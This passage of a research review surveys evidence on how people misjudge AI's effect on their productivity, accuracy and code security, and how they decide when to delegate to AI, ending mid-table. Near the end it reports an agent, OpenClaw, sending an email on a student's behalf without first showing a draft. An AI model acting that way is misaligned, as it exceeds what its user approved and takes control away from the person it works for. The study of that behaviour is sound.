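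In theory, her gain in value is at least as large as the speed-up on the tasks she would have done anyway, since she could have stuck to those. That speed-up is 1, meaning no change. The gain is at most 3.9, because she could have produced everything by hand in 3.9 weeks. These limits hold only if she divides her time to get the most value and knows how AI affects each task. If she overrates the website and builds it instead of doing more valuable work, she can produce less value than before.

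Respondents' answers also depended on how METR phrased the question. METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and also what fraction of that value they would have produced last month without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers did not match well. METR also expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found, so some respondents may have been thinking about speed even when asked about value.

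On one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later. METR notes that the 2025 figure fits what developers believed during its first trial, in which AI actually slowed them down. The match suggests that people remember their impressions consistently, but it gives no reason to think those impressions were right in either year.

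METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured the employees' output.

The researchers did look closely at the seven people who had claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions:

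- Two had published work that the researchers could inspect, and the researchers were confident that both had overstated their gains.
- Two described feats that did not fit the researchers' sense of what agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though the researchers thought it showed a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.
- Two gave too little information to judge.

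Extreme answers are the most likely to contain large errors, so the check provides little evidence about the typical claimed gain of 1.4 to 2 times. It does show how rarely outsiders can verify a claim. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month. METR treats this as weak evidence, because the question was hypothetical and much of the value of faster work goes to the employer. It suggests making the question real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. METR mainly advises companies that run their own surveys to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or people who study productivity rather than the workers themselves. It would also ask the same people the same questions again, so that this year's forecast can be compared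 with next year's report.

Not all repeated surveys show rising gains. The software company Atlassian surveys developers annually, and the share who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools probably haven't become that much less useful in a year. The respondents may have differed, or people may have become more cautious in estimating their savings, so changes in self-reports are a poor guide to changes in the tools.

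Studies that ask people about their productivity tend to find larger gains than studies that measure it. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found that positive results were more common for perceived effects than for objective or statistically tested ones. They also counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a single study typically used five. Surveys may show larger gains than experiments partly because they covered better AI. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later.

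### Code written and software released

Researchers can also look at what developers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before AI had spread as far. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

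A developer who judges her productivity by the code on her screen could therefore report an enormous gain without exaggerating, while her users would see a modest one. Demirer says in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers reportedly do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". His team attributes the shrinking gains to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. If reviewers can approve only ten changes a week, at most ten will be released, even if an agent writes 50.

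Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies build for internal use and do not measure quality directly. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and might have done so just as a busy period began. The researchers guarded against this by matching on recent activity and applying the same method to tools without AI, but only random assignment would rule it out.

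At Microsoft, the gain in finished changes was smaller than the GitHub figures for commits but still substantial. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review, than they would have otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was still 20% in March and April, whereas an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found that the gain had vanished by the third month.

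The Microsoft engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is the effect of adding command-line agents, not of AI as a whole. Merged pull requests also range from trivial to large, and engineers may split their work into smaller ones. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they work for a company that sells AI tools.

Heavy use of agents is a poor measure of output. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared agent use with commits over five weeks for 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They measured use in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Many of the extra tokens may have gone into useful work that never becomes a commit, such as research and planning. JetBrains also surveyed 412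 employees about AI, including how many hours it saved them, but the survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether those who reported saving the most time had produced more.

The AI companies' own figures are larger. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for their research output as a whole. Suppose coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, code output has since grown by a factor M, and AI has not helped with anything else. A standard economic model then gives a total gain of

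U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain U is about 2.8 times. M is too high if AI writes more lines to do the same job. Kwa takes a rough figure of 1.83 times as many lines from METR's first trial, which reduces M to about 4.4 and U to 2.1.

Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, whereas the median answer in an Anthropic staff survey in March 2026 was 4 times. AI may also help staff with the rest of their work, so the difference does not prove them wrong. Kwa's model also assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most useful. If they misjudge how much AI helps them, or write extra code because it is fun, they may produce more code without getting more research done.

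Epoch AI, a research group, asked three language models to estimate how long each pull request merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output estimated to need more than 24 hours of unassisted work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Even perfect estimates would give only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

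Secrecy can also limit outside checks. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also concerns the company's progress, so it cannot show whether employees judge their own gains correctly.

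A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant the same job of speeding up a script that trains a language model. It randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold tasks that suited AI best. But the result compares two models and doesn't show how long the job would take without AI.

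In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own first trial, that had both surveyed developers and run a field experiment on the same people with the same measure. The real gains from AI have probably grown since then, but no one has measured the present gap between those gains and what developers believe.

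## How people misjudge the time, effort and quality of work done with AI

Many programmers now refuse to do their daily work without AI, but most people will still do small tasks by hand if a researcher asks them to, so researchers can use these tasks to compare what people expect from AI with what it does for them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which reports three preregistered studies (with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance) of 2,691 people in total. They wrote 24 tasks that take less than five minutes each. Half were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. The rest were harder versions, such as adding seven numbers or naming five medallists. The AI was a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

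People can delegate too much even if they know exactly how reliable an AI is. The delegation threshold also depends on c, the time and effort needed to instruct the AI and check its work, and on u, the value of doing the task oneself. People set the threshold too low if they underestimate c, or if they underestimate u because they expect working alone to be harder than it is.

### Expected and actual savings

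In their second study, Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to predict how much time and effort the tasks would take, both alone and with help. Some imagined getting help from AI, and the others from another person. Meanwhile, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with the chatbot. Those with the chatbot had to send it at least one message per task. Participants rated their effort on a seven-point scale by answering five questions, such as how hard they had worked and how stressed they felt. The researchers discarded the few wrong or careless answers, so the results describe acceptable work.

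| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

On average, people predicted well how long they would take without AI, though they overestimated the writing tasks by about 22 seconds. With AI, the work took twice as long as they expected. AI saved 7.5 seconds overall, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On the easy versions of the tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 without it, so AI must have saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review, but added 41 seconds when people had to name the colour that results from mixing six others.

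To see where the time went, Yu and colleagues split the time with AI into three parts:

t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R,

where t_P is the time spent prompting, t_M the time the model takes to respond, and t_R the time spent reading and using the response. Prompting took 48.7 seconds and dealing with the response 37.6, while the model's own time was negligible. Prompting alone therefore took longer than the 43.3 seconds people had expected for the whole task. They probably left out much of the prompting, the reading or both, but this is an inference from the totals, since nobody asked them to predict the parts separately. Yu and colleagues suggest that people lack a vivid picture of working with AI, which makes the work seem shorter in advance.

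Some of the prompting time was spent on the task itself. Some participants wrote their own summary of a text and then asked the chatbot to comment on it, so they had done most of the task before they sent the prompt. Others pasted in the instructions, which cut the average time with AI from 102 seconds to 66. But on the easy tasks, even pasting took longer than working alone.

Reading an AI's answer can take longer than prompting for it when the answer is hard to follow. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with 1,237 people, included a logic puzzle on which participants expected AI to save them more than two minutes. Using AI made them almost two minutes slower, largely because GPT-4o gave long and confusing explanations. One participant asked it for simpler terms because the answer was "getting a bit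 abstruse".

Participants thought that a highly intelligent person would save them only about 11 seconds, much less than they expected from AI. Nobody did the tasks with a human helper, so it is unclear whether people judge human help more accurately or just expect less of it.

People accurately predicted how little effort the tasks would take with AI, but overestimated how much effort they would take without it. The actual effort saving was still about two thirds of what they expected, while the time saving was only 13% of what they expected.

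The companion study suggests that people mistake saved effort for saved time, which could also explain why the developers in METR's trial still believed AI had sped them up after weeks of work. The evidence is indirect. Effort and completion time were only weakly correlated (r = 0.26), and AI reduced effort even where it saved no time, but nobody varied effort to test whether time estimates would change too. If people learn the mistake from past sessions that felt short, frequent AI users should make larger errors, but they did not. People who dislike thinking hard did expect AI to save more time, which fits the explanation somewhat better.

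### Using AI and choosing it again

In the first of the three studies, 498 people each did four tasks and could use the chatbot if they wanted. They used it on 47% of the tasks, whereas people in the prediction sample had said they would use it for 33%. On the easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Almost nobody had said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people given this task used it.

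Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But the prediction sample was asked how they would *prefer* to do each task, with no chatbot in front of them. The researchers also counted a single message as AI use, even if the participant was only curious or wanted to check an answer. In the third study, one participant explained, "I used AI because it was there." The gap may therefore partly reflect how convenient the chatbot was.

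That study, with 592 people, tested whether experience corrects the error. Some participants had to do two tasks with AI and some had to do them alone, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. All of them then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had started with AI chose it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started alone used AI about as often as the control group, so the difference came from the initial use of AI.

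Those who had started with AI also agreed less strongly that the tasks were faster to do alone, but only by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Most people in both groups still leaned towards thinking that working alone was faster. Participants answered this question after choosing how to do the last two tasks, so some may have been justifying their choice. Others may have kept using AI out of habit. Still, the study shows that two tasks with a chatbot were not enough to teach people that it would slow them down on easy ones.

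In another experiment, experience with AI seems to have helped students predict its effect on their own scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared a control group with an AI group, most of whom had used AI in an earlier session. AI raised test scores by 3.9 percentage points. The control group predicted that it would raise their own scores by 25.5 points, while the AI group predicted 3.0. Even the AI group expected it to raise other people's scores by 11.2 points, so they had not learned that the effect was small in general. Both groups also underestimated how well they had done, guessing that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly when the true average was 51%.

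It is unclear how far the findings of Yu and colleagues apply to agents. Two minutes of prompting and reading can outweigh any saving on a one-minute task but hardly matter on a two-hour one. But an agent's user may need to write longer instructions and check far more output, so the time spent prompting and checking can grow with the task. The participants also had little at stake. Only about half of those who made predictions also did the tasks, and the researchers compared the averages of the two groups, not each person's prediction with that person's own result. The comparison shows that people expected too much overall, but not whether individuals could tell which tasks AI would speed up for them. Someone who could tell could still delegate well.

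### Judging the quality of one's own results

A person who delegates also has to judge whether the result is right. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They got 13.0 right on average but believed they had got 16.5. A much larger sample in earlier research averaged 9.5 without AI.

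Participants also estimated how many of the 20 questions ChatGPT would have answered correctly on its own. Their average estimate rose from 16.5 before the test to 17.7 (89%) after it, while ChatGPT's actual average over 100 runs was 13.7 (68%). Some estimates must have exceeded the maximum of 20, because the spread of answers is otherwise impossible, but the estimates also rose by more than a point in the groups with a normal spread. They rose even though participants did not learn during the test which answers were right.

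A second study with 452 people suggests that AI did not cause the inflated score estimates. Fernandes and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to work without AI and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their own score accurately.

| Group | Right answers | Right answers they believed they gave | Wrong answers | Wrong answers they believed they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
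| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

People who worked with AI and people who worked without it both overestimated their scores by nearly four points. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount.

The same four-point misjudgment can still do more harm with AI. Participants with AI thought they had made less than half as many errors as they actually had, while the others thought they had made more than 60% as many. In the model by Huang and colleagues described earlier, the expected return from checking is proportional to the perceived error rate. People with AI would therefore undervalue checking by 57%, and people without it by 38%.

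Lijo uses a model from search theory to show how such a mistake can make AI look faster than it is. Suppose a worker believes that the AI makes m times fewer errors than it does, and that a fault takes κ minutes to find on average. She stops checking κ ln m minutes too soon, and the extra faults that escape cost her the equivalent of κ(m − 1) minutes. Her net loss is

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

The participants with AI made about 2.3 times as many errors as they believed. If a programmer made the same misjudgment about faults that take ten minutes to find, she would save about 8 minutes of checking but lose 13 minutes to the faults she missed. Timing her work would show only the 8 minutes saved. The model assumes that she would otherwise check for exactly the right length of time, which real workers may not do. But Lijo also cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on a task just beyond the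 AI's abilities, in which consultants with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it.

Participants in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues were also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. With AI, their confidence averaged 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People without AI did about as well, at 61%, but they were less confident in their wrong answers, averaging 73.

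In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that people using AI engaged too little with the questions to notice when they were wrong. Many pasted in the question and accepted the answer. But people without AI had to work through every question themselves, and they overestimated their scores just as much. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) provides some support for Welsch's idea. It tested several ways of learning with AI on 85 people, who judged their own understanding most accurately when they had to write explanations for their future selves, which also took more effort.

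Without AI, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Aalto University reports that this effect "vanishes" with AI, which is too strong. Fernandes and colleagues model a person's actual share of right answers as Φ(θ) and the share they believe they got right as

Φ((θ + b)/σ),

where Φ converts a skill level θ into a proportion between 0 and 1, b is a general bias, and σ is noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. When σ is greater than 1, it pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle, so weak performers overrate themselves more. In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, which is close enough to 1 to be no effect. But bias alone also inflates low scores more than high ones. By these figures, someone with AI who gets 25% right would believe they got 48%, and someone who gets 75% right would believe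 they got 88%.

The researchers also found that people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only about 0.2, and people who overrate their test answers may overrate their knowledge of AI too.

AI can improve calibration. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were more confident than those without, but their confidence also matched their scores more closely. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45%, compared with 35% for those without access, so both groups were still badly overconfident.

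### Code that works but is insecure

Programmers can see whether their code runs, but they may not notice a security flaw until somebody exploits it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The 47 participants used an early OpenAI code model on five tasks. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), those who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code.

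Other experiments have not consistently found that AI makes code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which AI increased critical flaws by at most 10%, and another in which AI improved security on complex problems only. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers each did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a Gmail account with the user's permission. The developers were told that the researchers would evaluate security.

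On the Gmail task, 91% of developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 45% of those without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But no solution in either group was fully secure. For example, every version of the encrypted connection failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server.

Few developers realised that their code was insecure. After each task, they rated their agreement with the statement that they had solved it securely. They disagreed after 3 of the 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of the 44 without it. The difference could be chance, so the experiment does not confirm that AI makes developers more overconfident about security. It also cannot show whether they could tell secure code from insecure code, because every solution was insecure. Mousavi and colleagues used strict criteria.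 A single flaw made a solution insecure, and a developer who gave a neutral answer did not count as having noticed.

Developers may also fail to act on a risk they know about. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them code with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. The engineers tended to leave security until they reviewed the code, when they were often short of time.

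## Whether delegation follows belief or actual accuracy

In experiments, people decide whether to delegate to an AI largely according to what they believe about it and about themselves. These experiments separate belief from accuracy by fixing how often the AI is right, asking people how often they think it is right, and recording when they let it answer. The AI's accuracy can affect the decision only through what people notice or hear, such as a wrong answer, a colleague's warning or a published test score. Their beliefs respond slowly to its accuracy, and people also keep tasks for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

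### One AI with three accuracies

Biswas and colleagues gave 240 American adults the same simulated AI assistant for three tasks. They scripted its answers to be right on 30% of items that involved judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% that involved planning a day's travel, and 90% that involved answering general-knowledge questions about images. Each person did ten items per task, with the tasks in random order, for a total of 7,200 decisions.

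On each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and they earned a bonus based on performance. They then saw the correct answer, their own answer if they had given one, and the AI's answer even if they hadn't delegated, so they could learn about the AI without relying on it. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right and how confident they were in themselves.

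The paper gives its results as odds of delegating, the chance that a person delegates divided by the chance that she doesn't. The table converts the paper's regression coefficients into multiples of those odds.

| Comparison | Odds of delegating |
|---|---|
| Belief in the AI 10 points higher | × 1.20 |
| Belief in the AI 10 points higher, same self-confidence | × 1.21 |
| Self-confidence 10 points higher, same belief in the AI | × 0.86 |
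| Travel instead of grammar, same belief in the AI | × 2.3 |
| Images instead of grammar, same belief in the AI | × 3.2 |

People delegate more when they believe the AI is more likely to succeed, and this relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance. But delegation rises less steeply with belief than Biswas and colleagues suggest when they call belief its dominant driver. Someone who delegates half the time when she gives the AI a 30% chance of success would delegate about three quarters of the time when she gives it 90%. If she cared only about the bonus, she would switch from never delegating to always delegating once she thought the AI was more likely to succeed than she was. Individuals may have come closer to this than the averages show, because averaging people who switch at different points produces a smooth curve.

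The experiment also can't fully separate belief from accuracy, because the AI had only one level of accuracy on each task. For the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about three times as high on images, where the AI did best, as on grammar, where it did worst. The AI's accuracy may have influenced people in ways that their ratings missed, or people may have found the image questions harder to answer themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give some people an AI that was good at grammar and bad at images.

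Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief three to four points higher. Some of this probably reflects lasting differences between people, since an optimist will give high ratings in every task. The carry-over nearly vanished when each person was compared only with herself, but this check tends to underestimate it because each person changed tasks only twice.

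The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. By the paper's estimate, people who had just seen the AI get 90% of the image questions right began the next task about five points higher than those who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar items right. The carry-over therefore seems real but modest.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants knew they were using the same assistant, and a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at others. It would be a mistake, though, to keep relying on that impression after the new task had provided evidence.

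### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule states how far a belief should move in response to evidence. For a series of successes and failures, researchers often apply it through the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a person's starting belief as a record of α imagined successes and β imagined failures. After k successes in n real attempts, she should believe that the chance of success is

(α + k) / (α + β + n).

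The sum α + β is the number of imagined attempts behind her starting belief, and it measures how firmly she holds that belief. The next few results will quickly change her mind if the sum is two, but will hardly affect it if the sum is a hundred.

Suppose a programmer believes that an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and holds that belief as strongly as if she had seen it complete eight of ten tasks. She then gives it ten tasks and it completes five. She should now believe its success rate is (8 + 5)/(10 + 10), or 65%. If she lowers her estimate only half as far, she ends at 72.5%. If she delegates only when her estimate is above 70%, the full update would lead her to take the work back, while the half update would leave her delegating to an agent that fails half the time. If the agent completed half its tasks from the start, her estimate would fall to 70% after about five tasks with the full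 update and about 20 with the half update.

Biswas and colleagues found that participants updated their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model prescribed (0.52 of the full step). To calculate each person's full step, they needed that person's α + β, so before each task they asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. In the model, the two answers differ by 1/(α + β + 1), so someone who says 82% and 73% has an α + β of about ten imagined attempts.

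The researchers compared participants' reactions with the participants' own predictions of those reactions. Participants may have learned too slowly or exaggerated how much a single answer would sway them. Many also gave predictions that the model couldn't use, such as a higher belief after a wrong answer than after a right one. The strictest analysis kept fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. But when the researchers filled the gaps by assuming 5, 10 or 20 imagined attempts, they still got 0.47 to 0.49, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the unusable predictions or how the researchers handled them.

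### Dropping an algorithm after it errs

Other experiments seem to show that people react too strongly to a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could earn money from forecasts made by themselves, another person or a statistical model. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both, and some did neither. They all then chose whose forecasts for the next ten students would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

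In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Across the five studies, people who saw both the model's and the human forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better.

The participants' beliefs help explain this. The table shows how often they expected forecasts in the first study to be close enough to earn the dollar.

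| What they had seen | Model, believed | Themselves, believed | Believed advantage of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.5% | 37.0% | 9.5 points |
| Their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% | 20.4 points |
| The model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% | −4.4 points |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% | 5.1 points |
| Actual performance | 17.8% | 13.8% | 4.0 points |

People who had seen only the model's forecasts judged the model more accurately than people who had seen no forecasts. But they still overrated themselves, so they wrongly concluded that they forecast better than the model. Correcting people's inflated view of the model but not of themselves can therefore lead to a worse decision than correcting neither.

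The fall in their belief wasn't excessive either. Suppose someone's starting belief of 47% carried the weight of ten imagined forecasts, and she then saw 15 real ones, of which 18% came close enough. By the formula above, she should end at (4.7 + 2.7)/25, or about 30%, close to the 28% these participants reached. A different number of imagined forecasts would give a different answer, but a large drop was clearly justified. Even a single error should lower a high expectation considerably. The programmer who starts at 80% with ten imagined attempts should drop by about seven points after one failure and rise by only about two after one success.

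Beliefs don't fully explain people's choices. People who saw both sets of forecasts judged the model's advantage almost correctly, yet they too chose it less often than people who hadn't seen it perform. In a larger study with 1,036 participants, people made nearly twice as much error as the model when ranking American states by airline passengers. Among those who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. But they asked about beliefs and confidence only after the choice, so some participants may have adjusted their answers to justify it.

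People may also have expected to improve. In studies where participants were asked, they rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could reasonably choose her own judgment over the model's after a poor practice round, although in these studies she would have lost money.

People have no general aversion to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This fits with Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, in which participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human.

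Biswas and colleagues found that people learned slowly, while Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned algorithms. These findings are compatible because the first study measured how far beliefs moved after each answer and the second measured a single choice at the end, which a modest change in belief can reverse if the two options seem about equally good. People seem most likely to drop an algorithm when they expected far too much of it, see its errors, and have an alternative that they also overrate. They are more likely to keep delegating for too long when their initial belief is well above the threshold for delegating and the evidence arrives one result at a time. No experiment has varied these conditions together, so this explanation is tentative.

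### Misjudging one's own ability

An older account of reliance, associated with Lee and Moray's work on operators of automated machinery, is similar to Dzindolet's. In this account, people hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. The results of Biswas and colleagues fit this fairly well. If belief in the AI and self-confidence rise by the same amount, their effects on delegation nearly cancel, as expected if people compare the two.

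Dietvorst and colleagues found the same thing when they made success easier. In one study, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of within five. They became more confident in themselves but no more confident in the model, and fewer of them chose it, even though its forecasts had not changed.

If delegation depends on this comparison, people can delegate badly even when they know the AI's accuracy. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked people to sort 100 images into categories, such as dog breeds, by choosing among ten options. They told those who could delegate how accurate the AI was (77 of the 100 images correct).

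| Arrangement | Share of images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Either the person or the AI right | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did slightly better than people who couldn't, though the difference could be due to chance. They would have done better by handing every image to the AI. The AI did much better as the delegator. It passed an image to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below the human average of 71.7%.

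Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, the ability to tell what they know from what they don't. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Among the easier images, average certainty fell as difficulty rose. But among images that fewer than 70% of people could classify, certainty was about the same for the moderately hard and the nearly impossible, so people did not delegate the hardest ones more often.

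This conclusion is only partly right. Participants had a fair idea of when they were likely to be wrong. When they kept an image, they were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at the four levels of certainty. Comparing those figures with the AI's 77% would have led them to hand over every image below the highest level, roughly a third of them, but they handed over only 13%.

When the researchers explained this rule, participants delegated 34% of images, but their accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers enforced the rule automatically, accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

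The gains may have been small partly because the AI was less accurate than its average on the images people wanted to delegate. In the first experiment, people got 28.3% of images wrong, and the AI was also wrong on some of these, which made up 10.1% of all images. The AI was therefore right on about 64% of the images that people got wrong, compared with 82% of those they got right. Someone with a 68% chance of classifying an image correctly may gain little by delegating it if the AI is also more likely to get it wrong. Even a correct figure for the AI's average accuracy is a poor guide if people delegate selectively.

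Feedback barely changed how much people delegated in a third experiment with 289 participants. Half saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image, and they delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% among those who saw neither. The typical participant in either group delegated just one image in a hundred, although the groups were right only about 54% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with Fügener and colleagues' argument that their participants were not reluctant to use the AI. However, accuracy was far below that of earlier groups, so some of these participants may just have been clicking through the images.

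### Ownership, control and regret

People sometimes keep a task because they want to do it themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI agent to do, assuming it could do them completely. The 45 tasks ranged from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, and each person rated nine. People wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health and emotional support. They wanted the agent to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

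Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. For each extra point of trust, they wanted about half a point more automation, with both measured on five-point scales. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, but this effect was only about a sixth as large. People who expected to save money or had already used AI for the task wanted more. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

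These are answers to hypothetical questions, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Someone who wants to avoid a chore may talk herself into trusting the agent. "Trust" may also include more than reliability, since people can accept that an agent is competent but doubt its motives or its grasp of their feelings.

Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many people wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say. One wanted an agent to schedule appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or a veto, while 66% included a request for the AI to help or work alongside the person and 48% a request for it to do the task itself, with some including both. Some people may have assumed they could approve the result without having to ask.

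People's wish for approval may be stronger when an agent really acts for them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files and send messages, on five tasks. One was to write and send an email to a professor, using a test account. The agent sent it without showing a draft first. The students' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were very different for this task:

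| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
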